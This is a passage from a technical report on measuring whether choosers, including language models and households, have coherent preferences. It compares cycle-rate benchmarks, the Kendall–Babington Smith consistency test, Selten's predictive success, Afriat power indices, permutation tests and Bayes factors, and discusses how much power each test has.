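Even when a model compares all three pairs in a triad, its first two answers can rule out a cycle. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested how consistently language models judge long answers to questions. They call a triad "not testable" if the model prefers B to both A and C, because neither answer about A and C can then create a cycle. The same is true if B loses both comparisons.

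Transitivity constrains the choice between A and C only if B wins one of its two comparisons and loses the other. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Coin flips produce a chain like this half the time, and the third flip contradicts it half the time, so 25% of triples violate transitivity.

The coin-flip benchmark for a published cycle rate depends on which triads the researchers count. It is 25% if they count all triads, but 50% if they count only those where the first two answers still allow a cycle. If they exclude only the triads where B wins twice, as in Jahan and colleagues' illustration, it is about 33%. Jahan and colleagues report violation rates between 4.7% and 15.3% for three models but don't state the denominator. All three rates are below all of these benchmarks, but how far below depends on which one applies.

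### From coin flips to a noisy ranking

Coin flips are an extreme case. A more plausible chooser is the one from earlier who has a ranking but sometimes slips. If the true order is A, B, C and the chooser follows it on each pair with probability $q$, independently, a cycle can arise in two ways:

- The chooser gets AB and BC right but AC wrong, with probability $q^2(1-q)$.
- The chooser gets AB and BC wrong but AC right, with probability $(1-q)^2 q$.

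These add up to $q(1-q)\,[q + (1-q)] = q(1-q)$, which is the earlier $e(1-e)$ with $e = 1-q$. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives the same result for a list of any length, with each direction of cycle contributing half.

| Probability of following the ranking | Cyclic triads |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
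| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% |

The cycle rate barely distinguishes a chooser who follows a ranking 60% of the time from one who has no ranking. It becomes more sensitive as $q$ approaches 1.

If researchers pool repeated answers, $q$ is the probability that the majority answer follows the ranking, which can be much higher than the probability for a single answer. A chooser who follows the ranking 60% of the time has a cycle rate of 24% on single answers, about 19% on majorities of 11 and about 2% on majorities of 101. Individual answers can therefore be very noisy even when the cycle rate after pooling is low.

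### What a cycle rate under 1% shows

Researchers have reported cycle rates below 1% for some large language models. If errors are equally likely on every pair, the formula implies that such a model follows one ranking on about 99% of pairs. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, because people make more mistakes when two options are close, and Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgments were less transitive for items of similar quality.

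The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choice, builds this in. It gives each option a score and makes the better option's chance of winning depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

Suppose three options have scores of 6, 3 and 0. The chooser gets each neighbouring pair wrong 4.7% of the time, but the outer pair only 0.25% of the time. Its choices form a cycle 0.45% of the time. If the outer pair were as error-prone as the others, the cycle rate would be 4.5%.

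On a long list, a chooser can have a low cycle rate and still decide many pairs by coin flip. For example, a chooser might sort 100 options into five tiers of 20, always pick the option from the higher tier, and flip a coin when both options come from the same tier. A triad can be cyclic only if all three options share a tier, as they do in 3.5% of triads. About a quarter of those will be cyclic, so the overall cycle rate is about 0.88%. But the chooser decides 19% of all pairs by coin flip. If the same number of departures from a ranking were spread evenly over all pairs, the cycle rate would be almost ten times as high.

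A cycle rate under 1% therefore rules out a model that flips a coin on every pair, but it may show only that the model can sort the options into a few broad tiers. Such a model could still be coherent, because it could be indifferent between options in the same tier, but its values would be much cruder than a ranking of 100 outcomes.

The rate of cyclic triads also depends on the list. Adding options that are obviously better or worse than the rest lowers the rate for a chooser like this one, but a coin-flipper's rate stays at 25%. Pokharel and colleagues found that consistency rose with the number of items in simulations with Bradley–Terry choosers, but levelled off with real housing and emergency cases. We would expect it to level off if the extra cases come from the same population as the earlier ones, since a randomly chosen triad is then just as likely to be cyclic on a long list as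 on a short one.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's test

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the classic test based on cyclic triads in 1940. They wanted to know whether a judge who compares every pair can tell the items apart. If option $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons, the number of cyclic triads is

$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

The first term counts all triads. The second counts the non-cyclic ones, in which one option beats both of the others. Kendall and Babington Smith then turned the number of cyclic triads, $d$, into a coefficient of consistency, $\zeta = 1 - d/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of cyclic triads among $n$ options. It equals $n(n^2-1)/24$ if $n$ is odd and $n(n^2-4)/24$ if $n$ is even.

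One of their examples was a dog choosing among six foods. The University of Tübingen uses the same example in its documentation for software that runs the test. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. Five of the 20 triads were cyclic, and the maximum possible is eight, so $\zeta = 0.375$. The documentation calls this "moderate consistency". But coin flips also produce five cyclic triads on average, and they would be at least as consistent as the dog about half the time ($p = 0.51$).

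A coefficient of consistency is hard to interpret without knowing what coin flips would score. Their average $\zeta$ is $3/(n+1)$ for an odd number of options and $3/(n+2)$ for an even number. This average is 0.75 with three options, 0.375 with six and 0.09 with 30, so a score that is worse than chance on a short list can be far better than chance on a long one.

In Kendall and Babington Smith's original test, the null hypothesis is that the judge is flipping coins, not that the judge is coherent. A significant result means that the judge made fewer cycles than coin flips plausibly would. This avoids treating a weak test as evidence of coherence. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, notes that with five or fewer options, no result can reach the usual 5% significance level. Even with five options, coin flips produce a perfect ranking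 11.7% of the time, as the table above shows.

But comparisons can be consistent enough to reject coin flips and still depart from a ranking on many pairs. Iida proposes the test to check whether a decision-maker's comparisons rank the items, and with nine items accepts up to 13 cyclic triads out of 84 at the 5% level. Under the equal-error formula, 13 cyclic triads correspond to following a ranking on only about 81% of pairs. Iida would also accept a perfect ranking of three, four or five items, although coin flips produce those fairly often.

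Coin flips become very easy to reject with longer lists. Thirty options form 4,060 triads, and coin flips make an average of 1,015 of them cyclic, with a standard deviation of about 28. Someone who follows a ranking on only 65% of pairs produces about 924 cyclic triads on average, which is more than three standard deviations fewer. The test would usually distinguish this person from a coin-flipper, even though nearly 23% of the person's triads are cyclic.

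### Using the strength of each preference

Kendall and Babington Smith's count of cyclic triads can also be used to test the null hypothesis of coherence, by checking whether there are more cycles than a noisy ranking would produce. This test has little power if only a few options form genuine cycles, because random slips also produce cyclic triads. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, gain power by using comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the winning margin in a basketball game.

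Their null hypothesis is that each option has a score $\mu_i$ and the average margin between two options is the difference in their scores, $\mu_i - \mu_j$. The test estimates the scores that best fit all the comparisons, then adds up the squared differences between the observed and predicted margins:

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(\bar{Y}_{ij} - (\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j)\right)^2.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the pair was compared, and $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ is the average margin. If $R$ is larger than random noise would explain, the test rejects the scores.

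Singh and Davidov simulated 30 options with ten comparisons per pair and added cyclic preferences to only two triads. The classic count detected the cycles 7.8% of the time. A version that adds up the margins around each triad detected them 49.6% of the time, and the new test 81.8%. The classic count uses only the winner of each pair, not the margin. The new test uses the margins and combines the misfit across all pairs.

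Knowing which triads contain cycles would increase power further. In another simulation, with weaker cycles in three triads, a test aimed at exactly those triads had a power of 71%, compared with 37% for the general test. But with stronger cycles, a test aimed at the wrong triads had a power of only 35%, while the general test detected the cycles almost every time.

Some of the extra power comes from testing a stricter hypothesis. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B by 1 point, B to C by 1 point and A to C by 5 points. The ranking is transitive, but no scores can produce those margins, because the first two imply that A beats C by 2 points. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that failing their test doesn't prove intransitivity, which appears only when the cyclic part of the preferences is strong enough to outweigh the ranking. A system could therefore fail the test and still have a utility function,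 because a utility function only has to match the order of its preferences.

If the comparisons form no closed loop, no statistical refinement can make the test detect cyclic preferences, because some set of scores fits every average margin exactly and $R$ is zero for any chooser. On long lists, noise can also hide a few cycles. Singh and Davidov prove that with a fixed number of comparisons per pair, their general test cannot detect cyclic preferences if the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of options.

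Sparse designs, where most pairs are never compared and the rest are compared once, are even harder to test. Without repeated comparisons, a poor fit could come from cycles or from noise. Singh and Davidov solve this by assuming that researchers know in advance which options might be cyclic, and by estimating the noise from the other options. With six suspect options and a third of all pairs compared, the power was 43% for a list of 30 options and 31% for a list of 200. In practice, researchers rarely know which options to suspect, and Singh and Davidov think finding them may be as hard as detecting the cycles.

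The method also doesn't transfer directly to forced choices, which record a winner but no margin. Singh and Davidov describe a Bradley–Terry version that compares the observed and predicted shares of wins, and say it works well in preliminary experiments. But they consider designing a more powerful test for two-way choices an open problem. Researchers who can read a language model's answer probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did, can get something like a margin from a single question. This works because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that one option is chosen over another equals the difference between their scores.

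## How can consistency and power be scored together?

Suppose 90% of people pass a test that random choosers pass half the time, and 20% pass a stricter test that random choosers pass 2% of the time. People beat random choosers by 40 percentage points on the easier test and 18 on the stricter one. But they are 1.8 times as likely as random choosers to pass the easier test and ten times as likely to pass the stricter one. Which result is better evidence of coherence depends on how we weigh consistency against power, and economists and psychologists have proposed several ways to combine the two.

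### Pass rate minus area

Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defended the simplest proposal, which subtracts the area $a$ from the observed pass rate $r$:

$$m = r - a.$$

A score of 0 means people passed exactly as often as random choosers would. A score near 1 requires almost everyone to pass a test that almost no random chooser passes. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, the score cannot exceed $1 - a$, which is the test's power against uniformly random choice. The two-budget test with swapped prices of 1 and 2 therefore has a maximum score of 1/9, even if every buyer is coherent.

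Selten compared this score with two others that researchers had used, $r/a$ and $(r-a)/(1-a)$. The first is high when people pass much more often than random choosers. The second equals $1 - (1-r)/(1-a)$, so it is high when people fail much less often than random choosers.

We can compare the three by asking which theory would score highest if we already knew how people behave. Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A theory predicts that the outcome will fall in a certain set, which we can choose.

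| Outcomes the theory allows | Pass rate | Area | $r-a$ | $r/a$ | $(r-a)/(1-a)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The likeliest one | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| The likeliest two | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| The likeliest three | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

However many outcomes there are, the ratio is highest for a theory that allows only the most likely one, and the third score is highest for a theory that rules out only the least likely one. The difference is highest for a theory that allows exactly the outcomes with above-average probability, because allowing one more outcome, with probability $p$, changes the score by $p - 1/I$, where $I$ is the number of possible outcomes. According to *Theory as data compression*, a 2026 paper that recasts the score in terms of how far a theory compresses data, Selten rejected the alternatives because their best theories are extremely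 restrictive or extremely permissive.

Selten also derived the difference from axioms. The score should rise with the pass rate and fall with the area. It should also be the same for a theory that allows every outcome ($r = a = 1$) and a theory that allows none ($r = a = 0$), since both are useless. These conditions lead to a difference if we also require scores to average in the same way as pass rates and areas do. The score must then have the form $\alpha + \beta r - \gamma a$, and giving the two useless theories equal scores makes $\beta$ equal to $\gamma$, which leaves $\alpha + \beta(r-a)$. The ratio does not meet these conditions because it is 1 for the first theory and undefined for the second.

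These axioms are reasonable, but Crawford and De Rock note that others would produce a different formula. The ratio is more useful for judging a single system that has passed. If coherent systems always pass, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds of coherence by $1/a$. Tests with areas of 0.01 and 0.0001 have nearly identical maximum difference scores, 0.99 and 0.9999, but a pass on the second is a hundred times stronger evidence against random choice. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) reports both scores for each model it tests and notes that the difference tends to favour models that explain more of the subjects.

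### Spanish households

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, asked whether a good result on a revealed preference test is "a triumph for economic theory" or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. They applied Selten's score to consumption data from a panel of Spanish households, using Bronars's random consumers to estimate the area. The working-paper version, *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (2010), describes the panel as large and nationally representative, with broad coverage of goods. Beatty and Crawford concluded that accounting for the area can radically change how successful economic theory appears to be.

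Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, provides detailed figures for 671 Spanish households. Each household had eight quarterly observations of its spending on 14 categories of goods. Demuynck simulated 1,000 sets of random purchases for every household and calculated all three scores for four models:

- Ordinary utility maximisation, which GARP tests.
- The life-cycle model, in which a household plans its spending over time using the same utility function in every quarter and a constant discount rate.
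- A habits model, in which last quarter's tobacco consumption affects how much the household values goods this quarter.
- A stock-of-habit model, in which tobacco builds up an addiction that wears off gradually.

The pass rates and areas below follow from the scores by simple algebra.

| Model | Pass rate | Area | $r-a$ | $r/a$ | $(r-a)/(1-a)$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Utility maximisation (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
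| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 | 6.67 | 0.001 |
| Habits | 26% | 23% | 0.033 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| Stock of habit | 53% | 38% | 0.151 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

The 92% pass rate for GARP gives little support for utility maximisation, because random purchases pass about 91% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.008 to 0.033, so these data cannot distinguish the households from random choosers. The stock-of-habit model fits far fewer households but has a much higher score. With an area of 91%, even perfectly coherent households could have scored only 0.09 on GARP, so the low score is not evidence that the households were incoherent.

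The life-cycle model has the highest ratio because one of 671 households passed, while random purchases passed even less often. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from −6.5 to 19.8. The ratio's practical drawback is that one or two passes can determine the result when the area is tiny.

Testing the difference also requires a fairly large sample. Demuynck simulated experiments in which the true score was zero and found that a test meant to reject 5% of the time rejected 18% of the time with ten data sets. The rate fell to the intended 5% with about 250.

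Selten's score is useful for comparing theories that all fit reasonably well. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) used it in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* to analyze an experiment in which each subject made 50 choices between risky assets. More than 80% of subjects satisfied GARP at a CCEI threshold of 0.9. More than half of those were also consistent with expected utility, the theory that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. Random choices that satisfied GARP almost never fitted expected utility. Among subjects who satisfied GARP, two theories more permissive than expected utility scored highest, which explained many more people and still had high power.

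Predictive success describes a group, however, and gives no threshold for deciding whether a particular member is coherent. Boccardi (2017), in *What Can Be Learned from Behavior?*, addresses the related problem that a test may have power before anyone chooses but none once the choices are made. In the two-budget test, for example, a buyer who takes 50 units of the cheaper good on the first occasion cannot violate GARP, whatever they do on the second, while a buyer who takes 20 units still can. Boccardi objects that the score Beatty and Crawford used ignores such differences.

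### Measuring power after the choices

Andreoni and colleagues propose several measures of power that use the observed choices. The simplest is a bootstrap, which creates artificial subjects by picking each choice at random from those that real subjects made on the same budget. Suppose two people each choose from two budgets and neither violates GARP. Depending on their choices, a quarter of the artificial subjects might violate GARP, or none might. Uniformly random choices from the same two budgets violate GARP about 12% of the time.

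In the giving experiment, 77% of the artificial subjects violated GARP, compared with 9% of the real ones. Part of that gap arises because each artificial subject combines choices from people with very different tastes. It may give generously on one budget and keep everything on the next, although few real people would do both. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also draw each choice mainly from people who behaved similarly on the other budgets. As they tighten their definition of "similarly", the violation rate falls from 73% to 15%, but they have no objective way to decide how tight it should be.

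They also add random noise to each subject's own choices and find how much it takes to produce violations in 5% of the noisy copies. The test was demanding if that amount is small compared with the errors people naturally make. In the giving experiment, more than 85% of choices used only multiples of ten, so rounding gives a rough idea of the natural error. If rounding were the only error, the test would have been demanding enough for at least 38% of the subjects who passed. If other errors were about as large as the rounding, it would have been demanding enough for about 95% of them.

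Their Afriat Power Index needs no simulation. It is the CCEI in reverse. For someone who violates GARP, the CCEI measures how far the budgets must shrink before the violation disappears. For someone who passes, the power index measures how far they must grow before a violation appears. For any $g \ge 1$, treat $x^t$ as revealed preferred to $x^s$ whenever

$$g\, p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s.$$

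The index is the smallest $g$ at which these comparisons start to contradict each other. It is 1.1 for the buyer who passes in the earlier example, because each 100-point bundle would have cost 110 points on the other occasion. An index close to 1 means a slightly different choice would have caused a violation.

Multiplying this index by the CCEI gives the Afriat Confidence Index. It is below 1 for people who violate GARP and at least 1 for people who pass. The buyer in the violating example, whose bundles would each have cost 80 points on the other occasion, has an index of 0.8. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that researchers who regard a CCEI of 0.95 as a tolerable violation treat any Afriat Confidence Index between 0.95 and 1.05 as a pass on a demanding test.

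| Result | Giving experiment | Risk experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed a demanding test (0.95 to 1.05) | 82% | 75% |
| Clear violation (below 0.95) | 2% | 15% |
| Test not demanding enough (above 1.05) | 16% | 10% |

We can use these figures to assess each subject separately, which we can't do with predictive success. Andreoni and colleagues recommend starting with this index because it is easy to calculate. But it depends only on the closest pair of budgets, so someone who happened to choose near one crossing gets an index close to 1 even if every other budget crossed far from their choices. The index also measures distance, not probability, so it doesn't show how often an incoherent person would have chosen differently enough to fail.

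Andreoni and colleagues' last measure, the Optimal Placement Index, compares the budgets in an experiment with better-placed ones. For a choice on one budget, it takes the share of a second budget that would contradict that choice and divides it by the largest share possible if the experimenter changed the second budget's size but not its prices. In both experiments, the median subject's average across pairs of budgets was below 15% of the best possible value. When each budget was paired only with its best-placed partner, the median was 55–60%. People who kept everything for themselves scored 100%, because their choices fell exactly where budgets met. Andreoni and colleagues warn that in such cases the index can make a fairly easy test look perfectly efficient.

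### Making randomness the null hypothesis

In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the usual null hypothesis, as Kendall and Babington Smith did for pairwise comparisons. Their null hypothesis is that the buyer chooses at random, and they conclude that the buyer is approximately coherent only if the choices are too consistent to be plausibly random.

By a random buyer, they mean one who decides the proportions of goods without regard to prices or income. For example, a buyer might flip a coin between taking two units of cereal for each unit of milk and taking the reverse. The procedure is:

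1. Calculate the CCEI of the observed purchases.
2. For each purchase, keep only the proportions in which the buyer took the goods.
3. Shuffle these proportions among the budgets, and scale each one up or down until it uses the whole of its new budget.
4. Calculate the CCEI of the shuffled purchases.
5. Repeat for every possible shuffle, or for a large random sample of them.
6. Calculate the share of shuffles with a CCEI at least as high as the observed one. This is the p-value. Reject random choice if it is no higher than the chosen significance level, such as 5%.

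If the buyer ignored prices, each shuffled data set was as likely to occur as the real one. The real CCEI would then be in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of budgets and any distribution of proportions, so researchers don't have to assume that all divisions of a budget are equally likely.

In an example with nine budgets and two goods, the CCEI was 0.984. Of the 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine purchases, 2.49% had a CCEI at least that high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at 1%. With only two budgets, there are two possible orders, so the p-value cannot be lower than one half. Reaching the 5% level requires at least four budgets, since three give only six orders.

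Reversing the hypotheses also reverses the usual meaning of power, so Cherchye and colleagues use the word for the probability of recognising a coherent buyer. Elsewhere in this report, power means the probability of catching a random buyer, which in their test is at least 95% by construction if the significance level is 5%. But with a weak set of budgets, the test fails to recognise many coherent buyers. In simulations with two goods and buyers whose choices satisfied GARP at a CCEI of 0.99, it recognised 2% of the buyers with six budgets, 22% with eight, 63% with ten and essentially all with 14.

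The results on real data depended heavily on the budgets. In a giving experiment with 50 budgets, the test rejected random choice at the 5% level for 82% of subjects who divided money between themselves and one other person, and for 92% of those who divided it between themselves and two others. Cherchye and colleagues then applied the test to grocery purchases by 494 shoppers over 26 four-week periods. The median CCEI was 0.97, which most economists would regard as close to rational, but the test rejected random choice for only 30% of the shoppers. For the rest, choices that ignored prices could easily have produced an equally high CCEI.

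Testing quasi-linear utility, a stricter theory, gave clearer results. This theory assumes that one good, such as money left for other things, adds to utility at a constant rate. The median CCEI was 0.84, yet the test rejected random choice for 39% of shoppers. A CCEI of 0.84 on a strict theory can therefore be better evidence than 0.97 on a permissive one.

The test can still miss a coherent buyer. Someone who always wants exactly one left shoe for each right shoe has a utility function but buys in the same proportions at any price, so every shuffle reproduces the original purchases and the p-value is 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such tastes by assuming that more of any good is always strictly better. Rejecting random choice also doesn't prove coherence, because a buyer could respond to prices in a systematic way that no utility function fits. The test would classify that buyer as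 coherent if the purchases were still much more consistent than their shuffled versions.

### Bayes factors

People often answer the same question differently when they see it again, so mathematical psychologists, including Michel Regenwetter, Clintin Davis-Stober and Daniel Cavagnaro, state theories of preference as claims about choice probabilities. With three options there are three probabilities, one for each pair, and every possible combination is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. A theory allows the combinations in some region of the cube.

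Coherence can correspond to several different regions:

- **One ranking, followed more than half the time on every pair.** This allows six of the eight equal blocks that make up the cube, or 3/4 of its volume. The figure is the same as the area of a single triad.
- **One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair.** Each of the six rankings now has only a small cube with sides of 0.1, so together they fill 0.6% of the volume.
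- **A mixture of rankings.** Any ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The probabilities of those three statements must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, which is true in 2/3 of the cube.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose the rival hypothesis allows every point in the cube, and that before seeing any answers we treat all points as equally likely. The Bayes factor for a region is then

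$$B = \frac{\text{probability of the region after seeing the answers}}{\text{probability of the region before seeing them}}.$$

The denominator is the region's volume. If the answers make it practically certain that the true probabilities lie inside the region, the factor approaches one divided by that volume. It can be at most 4/3 for the first region but about 167 for the second. The stricter hypothesis gains more support because it rules out more of the possible probabilities, but it also loses more if the answers fall outside its region.

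The method can provide evidence for incoherence as well as against it, because a cyclic pattern of choice has its own region. It can also distinguish one noisy ranking from a mixture of rankings. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors this way on people's choices between gambles. They found that most people were transitive, but one noisy ranking fit some of them better and a mixture fit others better.

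The Bayes factor depends on which region researchers choose to represent coherence and on how likely they think each point is before seeing the data. Thresholds of 50% and 90% both seem reasonable, but their maximum Bayes factors differ more than 100-fold. The usual calculation also treats each answer as an independent draw and uses only how often each option won, so it misses any pattern across questions.

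### Restrictiveness and completeness

Pass-or-fail tests give a theory no credit for being nearly right. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang propose a measure of restrictiveness that does, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* They generate many artificial patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each as closely as possible, and compare the remaining error with that of a simple baseline:

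$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average error of the best-fitting version of the theory}}{\text{average error of the baseline}}.$$

Restrictiveness ranges from 0, for a theory that can fit anything, to 1, for a theory that fits artificial behaviour no better than the baseline does. If error is measured only as "fits" or "doesn't fit", and the baseline never fits, restrictiveness is the share of artificial data sets the theory doesn't fit, which Bronars called power.

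For example, take the theory that a chooser has a strict ranking of three options, with coin-flip predictions as the baseline. A quarter of the possible answer patterns are cycles, and the best ranking predicts two of the three answers in each. The average error is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{12}$, compared with ½ for the baseline, so restrictiveness is 1/6. This is lower than the triad's power, which is 1/4, because a cyclic chooser is still fairly predictable from a ranking.

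Completeness measures performance on real behaviour. Fudenberg, Liang, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan define it as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{theory's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. If we knew these frequencies, we could predict the choices with a 10% error rate. The best ranking gets two pairs wrong 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, for an average of about 37%. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the ranking's completeness is $(50-37)/(50-10)$, or about one third.

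Fudenberg, Gao and Liang plot restrictiveness and completeness against each other instead of combining them into one score. A theory is clearly better only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. They applied the approach to how people value lotteries, how they play unfamiliar games, and which villagers in India take up microfinance. Some theories with few parameters were very flexible, so counting parameters would have been a poor guide to how much the theories rule out. But if one theory is more restrictive and another more complete, the two measures don't determine which is better. Both measures also depend on the baseline and the definition of error, and restrictiveness depends on which artificial patterns researchers generate.

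### One data set, three verdicts

An invented example shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose a system compares four options, A to D, in all six pairs, and answers the full set in ten separate sessions. Every question lists the two options in alphabetical order. The answers follow the ranking B, D, A, C in five sessions and the reverse, C, A, D, B, in the other five.

**Predictive success** is the pass rate minus the rate at which random choices would pass. No session contains a cycle, so the pass rate is 1. Coin flips over six comparisons would fit a ranking 37.5% of the time. The score is therefore 0.625, the highest this design allows.

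Cherchye and colleagues point out that their method works for other kinds of data if there is a suitable measure of fit. Here we can count the sessions without a cycle. To test the null hypothesis of random choice, we shuffle the answers "first" and "second" among the six questions in each session. Each session has three answers of each kind, which can be arranged in 20 ways, and six of those have no cycle. The probability that all ten sessions would have no cycle is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so the test firmly rejects random choice.

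Over the ten sessions, each option in every pair won exactly five times. For the hypothesis that the system follows one ranking more than half the time, the Bayes factor is exactly 1, so the answers are no evidence either way. For the hypothesis that it follows one ranking at least 90% of the time, the factor is below $10^{-15}$, which is overwhelming evidence against it. The answers are about 390 times as likely under a fair coin as under the first hypothesis.

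Two other systems would get the same predictive success. One follows B, D, A, C in all ten sessions, and the other always picks whichever option comes first.

| Answers over ten sessions | Predictive success | p-value for random choice | Bayes factor for one ranking, followed at least 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B, D, A, C five times and its reverse five times | 0.625 | 0.000006 | below $10^{-15}$ |
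| B, D, A, C every time | 0.625 | 0.000006 | about 4,350 |
| Always the first option listed | 0.625 | 1 | about 4,350 |

The system that switches rankings is coherent within each session but not across all ten. Predictive success and the shuffling test were applied to each session separately, while the Bayes factor pooled the sessions. If we treat all 60 answers as one data set, the system contradicts itself on every pair, so its pass rate falls to 0 and its predictive success to about 0. The measures therefore disagree partly because of what we count as one data set.

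The system that always picks the first option fits the ranking A, B, C, D perfectly, because the questions list the options in that order. Only the shuffling test gives no credit for this, since shuffling ten sessions of "first" changes nothing. The data can't show whether the system prefers A to B or prefers whichever option comes first. Asking each question in both orders would show which, and would be better than relying on any of the three scores.

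### The choice of benchmark

All these approaches need some description of what incoherent or arbitrary behaviour looks like, and the choice of description can change which experiment appears to support coherence more strongly. Predictive success also equals the failure rate of random choosers minus that of real people, so we can calculate it for the experiments Andreoni and colleagues studied, using four kinds of random chooser:

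| Random chooser | Giving experiment | Risk experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| All divisions equally likely | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Equal average shares, less uneven splits | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Centred on the subjects' average choices | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Bootstrap from the subjects' own choices | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The giving experiment scores higher with three of the benchmarks, but the risk experiment scores higher with the other.

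One reply is to build the benchmark from people's real choices. That makes it more realistic, but it can also hide coherence. If everyone in a group has the same sensible preferences, swapping choices among them creates few violations, and a good test will appear to have little power.

Cherchye and colleagues assume only that their random buyer ignores prices and income. The buyer can favour any proportions, so the researchers don't need to specify a full distribution. This is a much weaker assumption than uniform choice, though it still covers only one way of being incoherent. Researchers who use Bayes factors can name several rivals, such as a coin-flipper, a cyclic chooser and a mixture of rankings, and report a separate comparison with each. Those who measure restrictiveness can leave implausible behaviour out of their artificial data, such as valuing a lottery above its largest prize.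 These approaches make the benchmark easier to defend, but researchers still have to choose it.

Crawford and De Rock describe another response, where we drop the question of probability and measure how costly a violation is. The CCEI estimates how much of the budget a buyer wastes, and a related index measures how much money a trader could extract by exploiting the buyer's cycles. These amounts are meaningful without any model of random choice. But to use them as evidence of coherence, we still need to know what an incoherent person would score. In the giving experiment, uniformly random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.88, so by this measure they wasted only about an eighth of the money.

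## Which incoherent systems would still pass?

A test that detects nearly every system that chooses at random may still miss almost all systems whose incoherence is milder or more regular. Few systems choose entirely at random. A language model without stable values might give mostly sensible answers with some noise, or follow a rule that has nothing to do with the outcomes it is choosing between.

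### Spending that is only partly random

Andreoni and colleagues simulated milder incoherence by combining several real people's choices into each artificial subject. In the risk experiment, 75% of these artificial subjects violated GARP when the choices could come from anyone, but only 44% did when the choices came from people who behaved very similarly. That 44% is no higher than the failure rate of the real subjects.

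Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, makes only part of each person's spending random. If someone really spent a share $w_k$ of the budget on good $k$, the simulated person spends

$$w_k^q = (1-\lambda)\,w_k + \lambda\,w_k^U,$$

where $w_k^U$ is a uniformly random share and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the money that chance allocates. With $\lambda = 1$ this is Bronars's random consumer, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the real person. Repeating the simulation for many values of $\lambda$ gives a power curve.

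Power can stay at zero over a wide range of $\lambda$. One example is the two-budget test with swapped prices of 1 and 2, when the real buyer splits the money equally between the two goods. The simulated buyer violates GARP only if it spends less than a third of the money on the cheaper good both times. If $\lambda$ is a third or less, the cheaper good always gets at least a third, so the power is zero. The power is 1/36 at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and reaches 1/9 only at $\lambda = 1$, when all the spending is random.

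Hjertstrand drew these curves for two giving experiments. In the first, which Andreoni and colleagues also analysed, some subjects faced eight budgets and others 11. In the second, 76 subjects faced 50 budgets. The table gives the power for the median subject.

| Share of spending that is random | 8 budgets | 11 budgets | 50 budgets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 30% | 6% | 28% | 76% |
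| 50% | 21% | 38% | 99% |
| 70% | 49% | 75% | 100% |
| 100% | 74% | 94% | 100% |

The first two columns cover only subjects who satisfied GARP. Most subjects in the 50-budget experiment violated it, so for that experiment Hjertstrand allowed violations as large as each subject's own. With eight budgets, the median subject could have spent half of every budget at random and still passed about four times out of five, but the same behaviour would almost never pass with 50 budgets.

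As $\lambda$ grows, these simulated shoppers move towards an equal split. Hjertstrand's second version keeps each average share at its real level, and its median power with 11 budgets is zero even when all the spending is random. Power must be zero for anyone who kept all the money, because the simulated choices can average 100% only if every one of them is 100%. Andreoni and colleagues report that 28% of subjects in this experiment always kept everything.

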